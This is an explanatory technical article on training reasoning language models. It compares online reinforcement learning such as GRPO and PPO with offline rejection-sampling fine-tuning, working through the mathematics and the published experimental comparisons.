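# Online reinforcement learning and offline rejection sampling for training reasoning models: costs and trade-offs

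## How the two training methods work

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. Developers build this ability largely by having a model attempt problems and then training it on its own attempts, using one of two methods. In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the model trains on each batch of attempts before producing the next. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the developer collects a large set of attempts beforehand, discards the wrong ones and trains the model on the rest. Online RL became the better-known method after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed in late 2024 and early 2025 how much it could improve reasoning. RFT is simpler to run, and several groups had used versions of it on mathematics problems well before then.

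### What the model starts from

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that might come next in a text. To generate a response, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the response ends. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge amount of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities, to make the token that actually came next more likely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same adjustment to a far smaller set of prompts paired with good responses, usually written by people.

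Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model a policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses, and training on the model's own attempts shifts that distribution towards correct responses.

Models do better on hard questions when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. SFT can teach them to do this, but it requires worked solutions. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *STaR* that writing these by hand for every interesting kind of problem costs too much, and that automatic templates only work where a general solution already exists.

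Final answers are much easier to obtain than worked solutions, and for many problems in mathematics and programming a computer can check them. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his online textbook, Lambert gives the example of summing the primes below 20. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a few lines of code extract the number and return a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the code runs the model's function on known inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. A checking program like this, called a verifier, can recognise a right answer without a record of how to solve the problem.

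### One problem, eight attempts

Suppose a model that has been through SFT attempts the primes problem eight times. Each complete response, including the reasoning, is a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model picks its tokens at random. Suppose three of them reach the correct answer, 77. The pass rate is the probability that a single rollout on a given prompt is correct. It can't be observed directly, but three correct rollouts out of eight give a rough estimate of 37.5%.

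The table shows how RFT and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) treat the eight rollouts. GRPO is the online RL algorithm most closely associated with reasoning models. Each weight shows how strongly the method pushes the model towards or away from a rollout.

| What the rollout does | Answer | Reward | Weight in RFT | Weight in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the primes from 2 upwards | 77 | 1 | 1 | +1.29 |
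| Adds them from 19 downwards | 77 | 1 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Pairs 3 with 17, 7 with 13, 11 with 19 | 77 | 1 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Counts 1 as a prime (two rollouts) | 78 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 each |
| Leaves out 2 | 75 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Lets in 9 | 86 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Lists the right primes, slips in the adding | 67 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |

RFT discards the five failures. The three successes become training examples, each a prompt followed by a target response. Fine-tuning weights them equally and raises the probability of every token in those responses by the same rule as SFT. The failures have no direct effect, so the only sign in the training data that 1 is not prime is that the correct solutions leave it out. The wrong responses become less likely only because probabilities must add up to one and the right responses now take a larger share.

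GRPO keeps all eight. It computes for each rollout an advantage, a number that expresses how much better the rollout did than its companions:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean reward here is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 = +1.29, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 = −0.77. The update makes the three correct rollouts more likely and the five wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these values. The eight values sum to zero, since three times 1.29 and five times 0.77 both come to about 3.87.

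Every token in a rollout gets the rollout's advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the outcome. In the rollout that listed the right primes but added them incorrectly, the correct list and the addition error both get an advantage of −0.77. One group isn't enough to distinguish the good step from the bad one. Over many groups, though, the correct list will appear more often in successes than in failures, so its net update will be positive.

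The weight on each rollout depends on how many rollouts in its group succeed. With one success in eight, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With seven successes, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. A group in which every rollout gets the same mark produces no update, because there is no contrast between right and wrong (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). RFT also gets nothing from eight failures, but it gets eight more training examples from eight successes, so it keeps training on problems the model can already solve.

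All-wrong groups are common on hard problems. At a pass rate of 5%, eight rollouts all fail about 66% of the time. A hundred rollouts, a typical number for RFT, would include at least one success more than 99% of the time. This difference comes from how many samples people usually draw, not from the learning rule. GRPO can also use larger groups, and with 64 rollouts per problem, all of them would fail less than 4% of the time.

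After the GRPO update, the changed model produces rollouts on other problems, and further updates follow. By the time it returns to the primes problem, its pass rate may have moved to 45%, it may have stopped counting 1 as a prime, and the eight new rollouts will contain whatever mistakes it makes now. Lambert notes that this kind of training can pass over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas ordinary instruction fine-tuning makes one or two passes. In RFT, the examples come from the model as it was before training and stay the same as the model changes.

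Both methods rely only on the verifier's score, which depends on the final answer and not on the reasoning. If a rollout counts 1 as a prime and then makes an addition error that leaves the total one too low, it still reaches the correct answer of 77 and earns the full reward. Both methods will then make its faulty reasoning more likely.

### From one round of sampling to thousands

The primes example contrasts two extremes of the refresh interval, which is the number of training updates made before drawing new rollouts from the updated policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares training that never refreshes its samples with training that refreshes them every 100, 10, 5 or 1 updates. Methods published since 2017 use a range of intervals.

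*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2023) introduced the name RFT. The researchers first fine-tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 grade-school word problems with worked solutions. In one round of sampling, each fine-tuned model then produced 100 responses per question. The researchers dropped responses with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic and kept one response for each distinct list of equations. They added these to the human-written solutions and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the mixture. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The 33-billion-parameter model did not improve, because its nearly 89 correct responses per question contained fewer than three distinct solutions.

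Iterated RFT repeats the cycle for a few rounds, each time sampling from the model the previous round produced. It is also called expert iteration, after a 2017 technique by Anthony and colleagues in which a slow search procedure finds good moves and a faster policy learns to imitate them.

STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues, came before RFT and applied the idea to written reasoning. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and put a few worked examples in the prompt. The model answered each question once, always choosing its most probable token. They fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that led to right answers, had the new model attempt the questions again, and repeated the process until accuracy levelled off. Questions that the model never solved contributed no training data, so they added a step called rationalization. They gave the model the correct answer as a hint,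 collected the reasoning it wrote to reach that answer, and trained on this reasoning with the hint removed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a model 30 times larger fine-tuned to give answers directly.

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) describes ReST, a method that separates data generation from training. It makes several training passes over each batch of generated data, and each pass uses only samples above a higher reward threshold than the last. Because ReST aims to match human preferences, it scores samples on a graded scale rather than marking them right or wrong.

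In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) adapted ReST to checkable problems as ReST-EM. They dropped ReST's rising reward thresholds because, with rewards of only 0 and 1, every threshold in between selects the same samples. They also left human-written solutions out of the training data and restarted from the base model in every round. Restarting did about as well on the training task as continuing from the last model, and much better on other tasks. With Google's PaLM 2 models, the gains shrank after a couple of rounds, which they suspected was due to overfitting to a small set of problems. They also found that supplying the answer, as STaR does, produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning.

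RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), introduced by Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), samples several responses to each prompt in a batch, fine-tunes the current model on the highest-reward response to each, and then moves to the next batch. It uses the same learning rule as rejection sampling, but its samples are nearly as fresh as those in online RL. The researchers wanted a more stable and lighter substitute for PPO, the standard algorithm at the time. PPO usually holds four models in memory at once, while RAFT can load its models one at a time.

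Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Earlier policy gradient algorithms used each sample for one update, whereas PPO makes several updates on the same batch. After the first update, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the samples. PPO corrects for this with an importance weight, which is the probability of a sample under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO also clips this ratio. With a 20% limit, a token from a good rollout gets no further push from that batch once it is 1.2 times as probable as it was at sampling. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts the usual number of updates per batch at between one and four.

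PPO measures each advantage against the forecast of a value model, a second network that predicts how much reward to expect and is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), replaces the forecast with the average reward of a group of responses to the same question, as in the primes example, and keeps PPO's importance weights and clipping. It also includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, though many later reasoning projects have switched this penalty off. The *DeepSeekMath* runs drew 64 responses per question and made one update before sampling again, the shortest possible refresh interval. DeepSeek later trained R1 with GRPO, and use of the algorithm then spread.

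### What "offline" means, and what it leaves open

Strictly, "offline" means that no new sampling happens during training, but writers on this subject use the word loosely. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the strict sense, with the model answering the whole question set in a single pass before training on the fixed results. One-round RFT fits this definition, but iterated RFT is often called offline too, even though it samples again after each round. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* calls its method offline because the dataset for each stage exists before training on it starts, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) also describes ReST's stages as offline. The use of "rejection sampling" varies too. Singh and colleagues use RFT to mean exactly one round, while *A Minimalist Approach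 to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses "rejection sampling" for RAFT, which resamples continually.

Learning is on-policy when the samples come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from an older or different one. Online training is also often slightly off-policy, because large systems generate rollouts and update the model in parallel. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes two common arrangements. If the copy of the model that generates rollouts receives new parameters only after every four batches, successive batches are zero, one, two and three updates old. If it receives them after every batch but runs four updates behind, every batch is four updates old. These samples are still much more recent than those in one-round RFT, which may be hundreds or thousands of updates old by the end of training.

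Offline training can also use incorrect solutions. Lu and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model attempt about 6,000 hard mathematics problems eight times each, and removed the problems on which all eight attempts had the same outcome. They then trained the model on 14,512 correct and 15,703 incorrect solutions, raising the probability of the correct ones and lowering that of the incorrect ones, without generating new rollouts during training. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse response, can also run entirely on samples from the starting model.

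Online reinforcement learning and offline rejection sampling differ in whether the model learns from failures as well as successes, and in how often the samples are refreshed. These two choices are separate, and every combination exists.

| Refresh of samples | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Never during training | RFT | DPO on a fixed dataset; PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 |
| At intervals | STaR, ReST, ReST-EM | DPO with periodic resampling |
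| Every update or every few | RAFT | PPO, GRPO |

GRPO and one-round RFT differ on both dimensions of this table. If GRPO performs better, the reason could be that it trains on failures or that it uses fresh samples. Separating these explanations requires holding one choice fixed. Xiong and colleagues run RAFT and GRPO on the same schedule. Shao and colleagues keep the filter the same and compare ordinary RFT with a version that samples from the current policy.

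## What the mathematics says about the difference

Online RL and RFT both try to raise the pass rate, and a short calculation shows that their updates are closely related. The calculation is simplest when samples are fresh and only successes count. Older samples and failed rollouts each change the result in a different way.

### The gradient of the pass rate

For a single prompt, π(y) is the probability that the model gives the response y. The reward R(y) is 1 if y is right and 0 if wrong. The pass rate p is the sum of π(y) over all right responses. To raise p, training needs its gradient ∇p, the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases p fastest.

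There are far too many right responses to list, so a program can't compute ∇p directly. It can estimate it from samples, thanks to an identity from calculus: ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). Putting this into the sum gives

∇p = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

where the sum runs over all responses. The factor π(y) makes the right-hand side an average over responses drawn from the model. A program can therefore draw N rollouts, multiply each one's ∇log π(y) by its reward, and average the results. Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

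SFT on a response y also moves the parameters along ∇log π(y). With a reward of 1 or 0, REINFORCE does this for every correct rollout and ignores the wrong ones. In the primes example, it adds the SFT gradients for the three successes and divides by eight. Fine-tuning on accepted samples from the current policy therefore has the same expected gradient as REINFORCE, apart from a constant factor that can be included in the learning rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, remark that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model generates its own training outputs.

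The log probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the derivation also justifies giving every token its rollout's reward, which makes the credit for each token noisy but correct on average.

### Pooling the samples or averaging by prompt

RFT usually pools all accepted samples into one dataset, which weights prompts by their pass rates if each gets the same number of rollouts. With 100 rollouts each, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 supplies about 90 training examples and one with a pass rate of 0.05 supplies about five, so the easy prompt counts 18 times as much. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) drew 192 responses to each of 100 counting problems from a 4-billion-parameter model and kept the correct ones. The 34 hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 responses he kept, or about 7%.

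The alternative is to average the accepted samples within each prompt first, and then average over prompts. This gives each prompt one vote, and it also changes what training maximises:

∇log p = ∇p ÷ p = average of ∇log π(y) over right responses

Averaging by prompt follows the gradient of the log pass rate, while pooling follows the gradient of the pass rate itself. On the log scale, raising a prompt's pass rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%.

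GRPO falls between the two, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1−p)). Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and elsewhere, in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), express each method as a weight on ∇p:

| Pass rate | REINFORCE, or RFT with pooled samples | GRPO | RFT averaged by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.6 | 20 |
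| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |

GRPO puts extra weight on the hardest prompts and also on the easiest, which neither form of RFT does.

These weights assume unlimited samples. With N rollouts per prompt, averaging by prompt gives a weight of (1 − (1−p)^N) ÷ p, which never exceeds N, because a prompt with no success contributes nothing. With eight rollouts, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 gets a weight of about 7.7 instead of 100. In *SERA*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) give harder prompts a larger share of the same total number of rollouts, using each prompt's earlier results to estimate its pass rate. They tested this on image classification, where they could compute the exact gradient and knew the true pass rates. At an average of 128 samples per image, the cosine similarity between the sampled and exact gradients (1 means the same direction)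 rose from 0.43 to 0.63.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of weight matters. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other objective to the plain pass rate. On a single prompt, the gradients of all the objectives point in the same direction, and a model that could solve every prompt would reach the same optimum under each. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for the logarithm. The gradient of log p is a weighted sum, over every k, of the gradients of pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Training on log p therefore also rewards a model for solving a problem once in many tries. Davis and Recht's argument holds at the optimum, but real runs stop long before a model solves every prompt, so the weights influence which prompts improve first.

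### What one perfect round would achieve

The match between RFT and REINFORCE holds only for the first update after sampling. After that, an online method draws new rollouts, while RFT goes on training on samples from the old model. For any one prompt, those samples follow the old model's distribution with the wrong responses taken out:

q(y) = π_old(y) ÷ p for right responses, and 0 for wrong ones

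Fine-tuning makes the samples as probable as possible. With unlimited samples, the best fit matches q exactly, so one round ideally produces the old model conditioned on being right. In the primes example, every right response becomes 1 ÷ 0.375, or about 2.67, times as probable, so the three ways of adding the primes keep the same odds relative to one another.

The usual measure of how far q lies from the old model is the KL divergence, the average over q of the log of q's probability divided by the old model's. That ratio is 1/p for every response q can produce, so the divergence is log(1/p). With natural logarithms, this is about 1.0 at a pass rate of 0.375, 3.0 at 0.05 and 6.9 at 0.001. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that q is the closest to the old model of all distributions that produce only correct responses. The change per token is also small,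 since a divergence of 3.0 spread over 2,000 tokens of reasoning averages 0.0015 per token.

A model fitted perfectly to one round of accepted samples would therefore solve every training prompt that has an accepted sample, every time. Sampling again from that model would add nothing, because conditioning on success twice is the same as conditioning on it once.

Online RL can have the same ideal endpoint. REINFORCE alone doesn't determine one, since a policy that recites a single right solution scores as well as a policy that keeps them all. Dymetman shows that adding a KL penalty for leaving the original model, and then shrinking that penalty towards zero, singles out q. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the successive pass rates of GRPO with such a penalty, assuming that every iteration reaches its optimum. Leaving out a small stabilising constant,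 the rule is

new p = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p₀) ÷ p₀) × exp(−1 ÷ (β√(p(1−p)))))

where p₀ is the starting pass rate, p is the pass rate after the previous iteration and β is the strength of the penalty. The previous policy enters only through its pass rate. Starting from 0.375 with β = 1, the pass rate goes to 0.83, 0.89 and 0.94. With β = 0.1, the first iteration already brings it almost to 1. Under these assumptions, repeated sampling adds little unless the penalty is strong.

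### What repeated sampling can still add

Real training falls short of this ideal in several ways. The simplest is that some prompts have no accepted sample. At a pass rate of 0.001, 192 draws have about a 17.5% chance of including a success, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 draws. In Chaudhry's experiment, five of the 100 problems had no right response after 192 draws each, so RFT had no examples from them.

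GRPO does worse on such a prompt at first, because a group of eight samples contains a success less than 1% of the time. But it returns to the prompt later, and by then training on other prompts may have raised the pass rate, since all prompts share the model's parameters. If the pass rate rises from 0.001 to 0.05, a group of eight will contain a success about 34% of the time. One-round RFT cannot benefit from this, because it collects all its samples before training begins.

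Neither method can improve a model whose pass rate is exactly zero. Davis and Recht point out that no version of policy gradient can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a right answer. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) report a probable example in *RL in Name Only?*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. It scored 0% before training and after each of three methods, including GRPO.

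Even when a prompt has accepted samples, the model may not fit them perfectly. A model that matched q would choose each token according to this rule:

new probability of a token = old probability × (chance of success after the token) ÷ (chance of success before it)

To follow the rule, the model has to estimate accurately how promising every partial solution is. This is easy when a solution has just made an obvious mistake, such as counting 1 as a prime. But when there are two possible approaches to a hard problem, predicting which will work can be nearly as hard as solving it. The result about a perfect round covers only the training prompts, and a model that memorises the right choices for those won't necessarily do better on new ones.

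Dymetman illustrates imperfect fitting with a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model generates sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The trained model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it cannot reproduce q. The starting model is correct about 35% of the time. The closest possible fit to q, which is the target of one-round RFT, is correct only 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a very weak KL penalty gets close to 100% by putting 99.6% of the probability on one sequence, leaving almost none for the other eight correct ones.

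The two methods fail differently because they minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) explains that RFT minimises the forward divergence, which is large when the model gives too little probability to any response that q produces. The model therefore learns to cover all the right responses, even if it also produces some wrong ones. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, which penalises wrong responses heavily and missing right ones very little. When the fit is imperfect, RFT thus tends to leave mistakes and reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety, a loss that several groups have measured in trained models.

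Imperfect fitting also explains why a second round of RFT can help. Because q contains only correct responses, its divergence from any model with pass rate p is at least log(1/p), and it equals this bound for the old model. So if training brings the model closer to q, even partially, its pass rate must rise. Repeating the process with filtered samples from the improved model can keep raising the pass rate until the model can get no closer to its own filtered samples.

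### What failed rollouts add

REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 gives wrong rollouts no weight. Most online methods subtract a baseline b from every reward, so a right rollout gets a weight of 1 − b and a wrong one gets −b. This does not change the expected gradient, because b multiplies the average of ∇log π(y) over responses sampled from π, which is zero. That average equals the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities, and the sum is always 1.

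Davis and Recht prove a more general result for any method that weights a rollout based only on whether it is right and how many others in its group are right. For a single prompt, the expected update always lies along ∇p, and the weights affect only its size. This applies to GRPO and to training on successes alone, failures alone or both. On average, then, training on failures adds no update direction that training on successes doesn't already provide.

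Failed rollouts help by reducing noise. Suppose the gradients of right and wrong rollouts are about equally large and mostly unrelated to correctness. The noise per rollout is then roughly proportional to the average squared weight, which is p (the pass rate) when training on successes only and p(1−p) when the baseline b is set to p. At a pass rate of 0.9, the baseline cuts the noise tenfold, from 0.9 to 0.09. At 0.05, it cuts the noise by only 5%. Failures are therefore most useful on prompts the model usually solves. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, subtracting a baseline generally reduced the variance of the gradient, particularly with few rollouts.

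Without a baseline, training on any correct rollout raises that rollout's probability, so which of several correct solutions gains depends on which happen to be sampled. This would tend to make the model's outputs less diverse, consistent with Xiong and colleagues' observation that outputs lost diversity faster when they trained only on successes.

A badly placed baseline can add noise. Xiong and colleagues used rewards of 1 and −1, which give the same expected gradient as 1 and 0 apart from a factor of two. At a pass rate of 0.05, the average squared weight is 1, against 0.19 when the group mean is subtracted. When every rollout in a group is wrong, plain REINFORCE makes them all less likely without indicating what should replace them. Xiong and colleagues found that training on such prompts could significantly harm the model, and they attribute most of GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE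 to skipping them.

GRPO skips them automatically, since a unanimous group produces no update. Chen and colleagues give the probability that a group of N contains both a success and a failure:

1 − (1−p)^N − p^N

With pass/fail rewards, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both passes and failures. The chance of getting such a group with eight rollouts is about 8% at a pass rate of 0.01, 99% at 0.5 and 34% at 0.95. With 64 rollouts, it rises to 47% at 0.01 and 96% at 0.95. GRPO therefore favours prompts of middling difficulty and uses computing time on rollouts that don't affect training.

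If GRPO's advantage comes from the filter, RFT should improve when trained on the same selection of prompts. Chaudhry tested this by keeping only the 73 problems that the starting model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. He predicted that this would recover most of GRPO's lead over RFT, but RFT scored no better than it had with all 100 problems. GRPO's score also hardly changed, as expected if it was already ignoring the other 27.

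### Reusing rollouts from an older policy

When PPO or GRPO makes several updates on one batch, importance weights correct for the change in the policy. If π_old generated the rollouts, then

∇p = average of (π(y) ÷ π_old(y)) R(y) ∇log π(y) over responses drawn from π_old

The correction gives more weight to responses that have become more probable and less to those that have become less probable. It is exact on average, provided the old policy could have produced every response that the new one can.

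The weights have high variance because the weight of a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios, and small changes compound. Suppose the log of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, which means the ratio typically varies by about 5%. Over 1,000 tokens, the weights vary so much that about 12 rollouts carry only as much information as one fresh rollout. Over 4,000 tokens, it takes about 22,000 rollouts. A few rollouts with enormous weights dominate the average, and this gets worse the longer the policy trains without new samples.

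PPO and GRPO limit the problem by using a separate ratio for each token. This keeps the weights near 1, although it ignores the fact that the preceding tokens have also become more or less probable. They then clip the ratio. Mroueh writes out what clipping does for each sign of the advantage. With a 20% limit, the ratio w enters the objective as follows:

- in a right rollout, as the smaller of w and 1.2
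- in a wrong rollout, as the larger of w and 0.8

For wrong rollouts, the batch likewise stops pushing a token's probability down once it has fallen to 0.8 times its value at sampling. Clipping does not block updates that reverse a change in the wrong direction, so the batch still pushes up a token from a right rollout if it has become less probable.

Xiong and colleagues tested importance weights and clipping on RAFT, which trains only on successes and makes several updates per batch. Using both improved RAFT, but importance weights without clipping made it worse than using neither. The researchers suspect that clipping rarely takes effect, but does so when the ratio is far from 1 and a single update could do serious damage.

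One-round RFT uses no importance weights because it fits a fixed target, q, that depends only on the old model, instead of estimating the current gradient. Adding weights would turn it into an off-policy estimate of ∇p, with the variance that involves, and weights still couldn't recover solutions the old model never produced.

### Does GRPO reduce to filtered supervised learning?

Samineni and colleagues argue that GRPO, as people use it on language models, amounts to repeated supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples. They begin with the GRPO formula and simplify it:

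1. They drop the KL penalty.
2. They assume that every importance ratio stays within the clipping range, so that clipping has no effect.
3. They note that all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, and move it outside the sum over tokens.
4. Since the reward is only 1 or 0, they split the rollouts into right and wrong ones. The formula now raises the probability of the right rollouts by one weight and lowers that of the wrong ones by another.
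5. They replace GRPO's two weights with equal ones.

The resulting loop samples from the current model, checks the answers, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and trains the model to make right responses more likely and wrong ones less likely.

Most of these steps hold up for typical runs. Many reasoning projects omit the KL penalty. The importance ratios are exactly 1 at the first update on a batch, which is the only update in the original *DeepSeekMath* runs. With more updates per batch the ratios move away from 1, and the experiments on RAFT suggest that clipping then matters. Samineni and colleagues put clipping back into their own loop. GRPO gives each rollout a single advantage, but in PPO the value model gives each token its own, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The split into two groups fails when the verifier awards partial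 credit, such as for the share of tests a program passes.

The equal weights are the largest departure from GRPO. Mroueh shows that, at a pass rate of p, GRPO weights a right rollout by √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one by √(p/(1−p)). Both weights are 1 when p is 0.5. When p is 0.05, a right rollout gets 4.4 and a wrong one 0.23, and when p is 0.95 these weights are reversed. With equal weights, the loop becomes REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1, except that it skips groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. By Davis and Recht's result, the update for each prompt still points in GRPO's direction on average, but the relative size of the updates for easy and hard prompts is different.

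In the tests by Samineni and colleagues, the loop came close to GRPO when it used both right and wrong responses. On grade-school mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 92.1% and the loop 91.5%. The gap was wider on Countdown with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training on Countdown, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.4% |
| Loop with right and wrong responses | 65.9% |
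| Loop with right responses only | 53.6% |
| Loop with wrong responses only | 0% |

With a 0.5-billion-parameter model the order changed, and training only on correct responses did best, with 44.0% against GRPO's 37.7%. These results support a rough equivalence between GRPO and the loop, but they don't settle how much the incorrect responses contribute.

Noise probably explains why training on wrong responses alone collapsed completely on Countdown, even though every such weighting gives updates in the same direction on average. The model started near zero there, so nearly all its rollouts were wrong and any useful signal was tiny. On grade-school mathematics, where the same model started at 22.7%, training on wrong responses alone brought it to 76.0%, close to GRPO's 78.2%.

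Samineni and colleagues also use their analysis to explain why models trained with GRPO write longer responses. The original GRPO formula divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which the policy gradient does not do. As a result, each token in a long wrong response is penalized less than each token in a short one. In their Countdown runs, wrong responses grew much longer when training included failures and stayed about the same length when it didn't. But the division can't be the only cause, because Chaudhry averaged the loss over all tokens instead of within each response, and his GRPO models still wrote longer reasoning than his RFT models.

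"Supervised learning" accurately describes the loop's update on right responses but fits the rest of the loop less well. Ordinary SFT never trains a model away from a response, and its examples don't change as the model learns. Samineni and colleagues attribute the method's value to sampling from the current policy and filtering by outcome, so their argument doesn't imply that one batch of filtered samples, collected in advance, would work as well. Chaudhry tested that stronger claim with the same prompts and verifier for both methods, and GRPO beat one-round RFT by 8 to 11 percentage points on new problems.

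## Experiments that compare the methods on the same problems

Several studies have directly compared filtered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO beat one-round RFT by 8 to 11 points. Other researchers found the two approaches almost equal, and in an early study filtered fine-tuning did slightly better. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study held equal between the methods.

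### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both methods need to start from the same model and use the same problems and verifier. Researchers then have to choose whether to give both methods the same number of rollouts, updates or GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the processors that run the model). They can rarely match all three. RFT makes several passes over the responses it keeps, while GRPO often uses each batch only once, so two runs with the same number of rollouts can differ several-fold in their number of updates.

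Tuning also takes computing time. Both methods have settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. A method tuned through a long search has an advantage over one run with default settings.

Some comparisons don't show how RFT would perform, because the supervised side learns from solutions the model didn't write. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Online RL raised their accuracy, but SFT did not, whether the solutions came from people or from a stronger 7-billion-parameter model. Human solutions cut the smallest model's score on MATH from 22.6% to 8.0%, which the researchers attributed to the many intermediate steps that people leave out. RFT avoids this problem because the model imitates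 its own solutions.

### Iterated RFT against PPO in 2024

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared methods that learn from the model's own attempts, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For iterated RFT, which they call expert iteration, the model answered every training question 96 times. The researchers removed wrong and duplicate solutions, fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the rest, and repeated the cycle until accuracy on held-out questions stopped rising. For PPO, the model produced 1,024 rollouts at a time, four per question, and made four passes over each batch before sampling again.

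The researchers tested on GSM8K and on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. In some runs the model first went through SFT on human-written solutions, while in others it started from two worked examples in the prompt. The table gives greedy accuracy, the score when the model always picks its most probable token. Where the researchers ran several versions of PPO, the table shows the best one.

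| Test and starting point | Model size | Before | Iterated RFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after SFT | 7 billion | 41% | 48% | 46% |
| GSM8K, after SFT | 13 billion | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| GSM8K, no SFT | 7 billion | 5% | 31% | 32% |
| GSM8K, no SFT | 13 billion | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| SVAMP, no SFT | 7 billion | 6% | 58% | 44% |
| SVAMP, no SFT | 13 billion | 5% | 69% | 52% |

The two methods scored similarly on GSM8K. The test has 1,319 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a gap of one or two points is weak evidence that either method is better. The methods differ clearly only on SVAMP, where iterated RFT did better.

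After SFT, PPO reached its best accuracy with about 60,000 rollouts, while iterated RFT used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day to train, because PPO's memory needs slowed its sampling and required smaller batches. When the researchers cut the responses per question from 96 to 4 in the runs without SFT, iterated RFT needed more rounds but far fewer rollouts, about as many as PPO, and lost only a few points of accuracy. No method needed more than about a million rollouts.

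PPO was harder to keep stable. Without a KL penalty, it collapsed after about a hundred updates. It also often collapsed when it started from the pretrained model and the researchers sampled at a high temperature, which makes the model's choices more random.

The researchers also tried learning from failures offline. They labelled each step of a solution good or bad according to how often attempts that continued from it reached the right answer. They trained a model to write steps that matched the labels, and at test time prompted it for good steps. The model scored 45% at the smaller size and 51% at the larger, below iterated RFT at both. Results improved as the share of good steps in the training data grew, and were worst with an even split.

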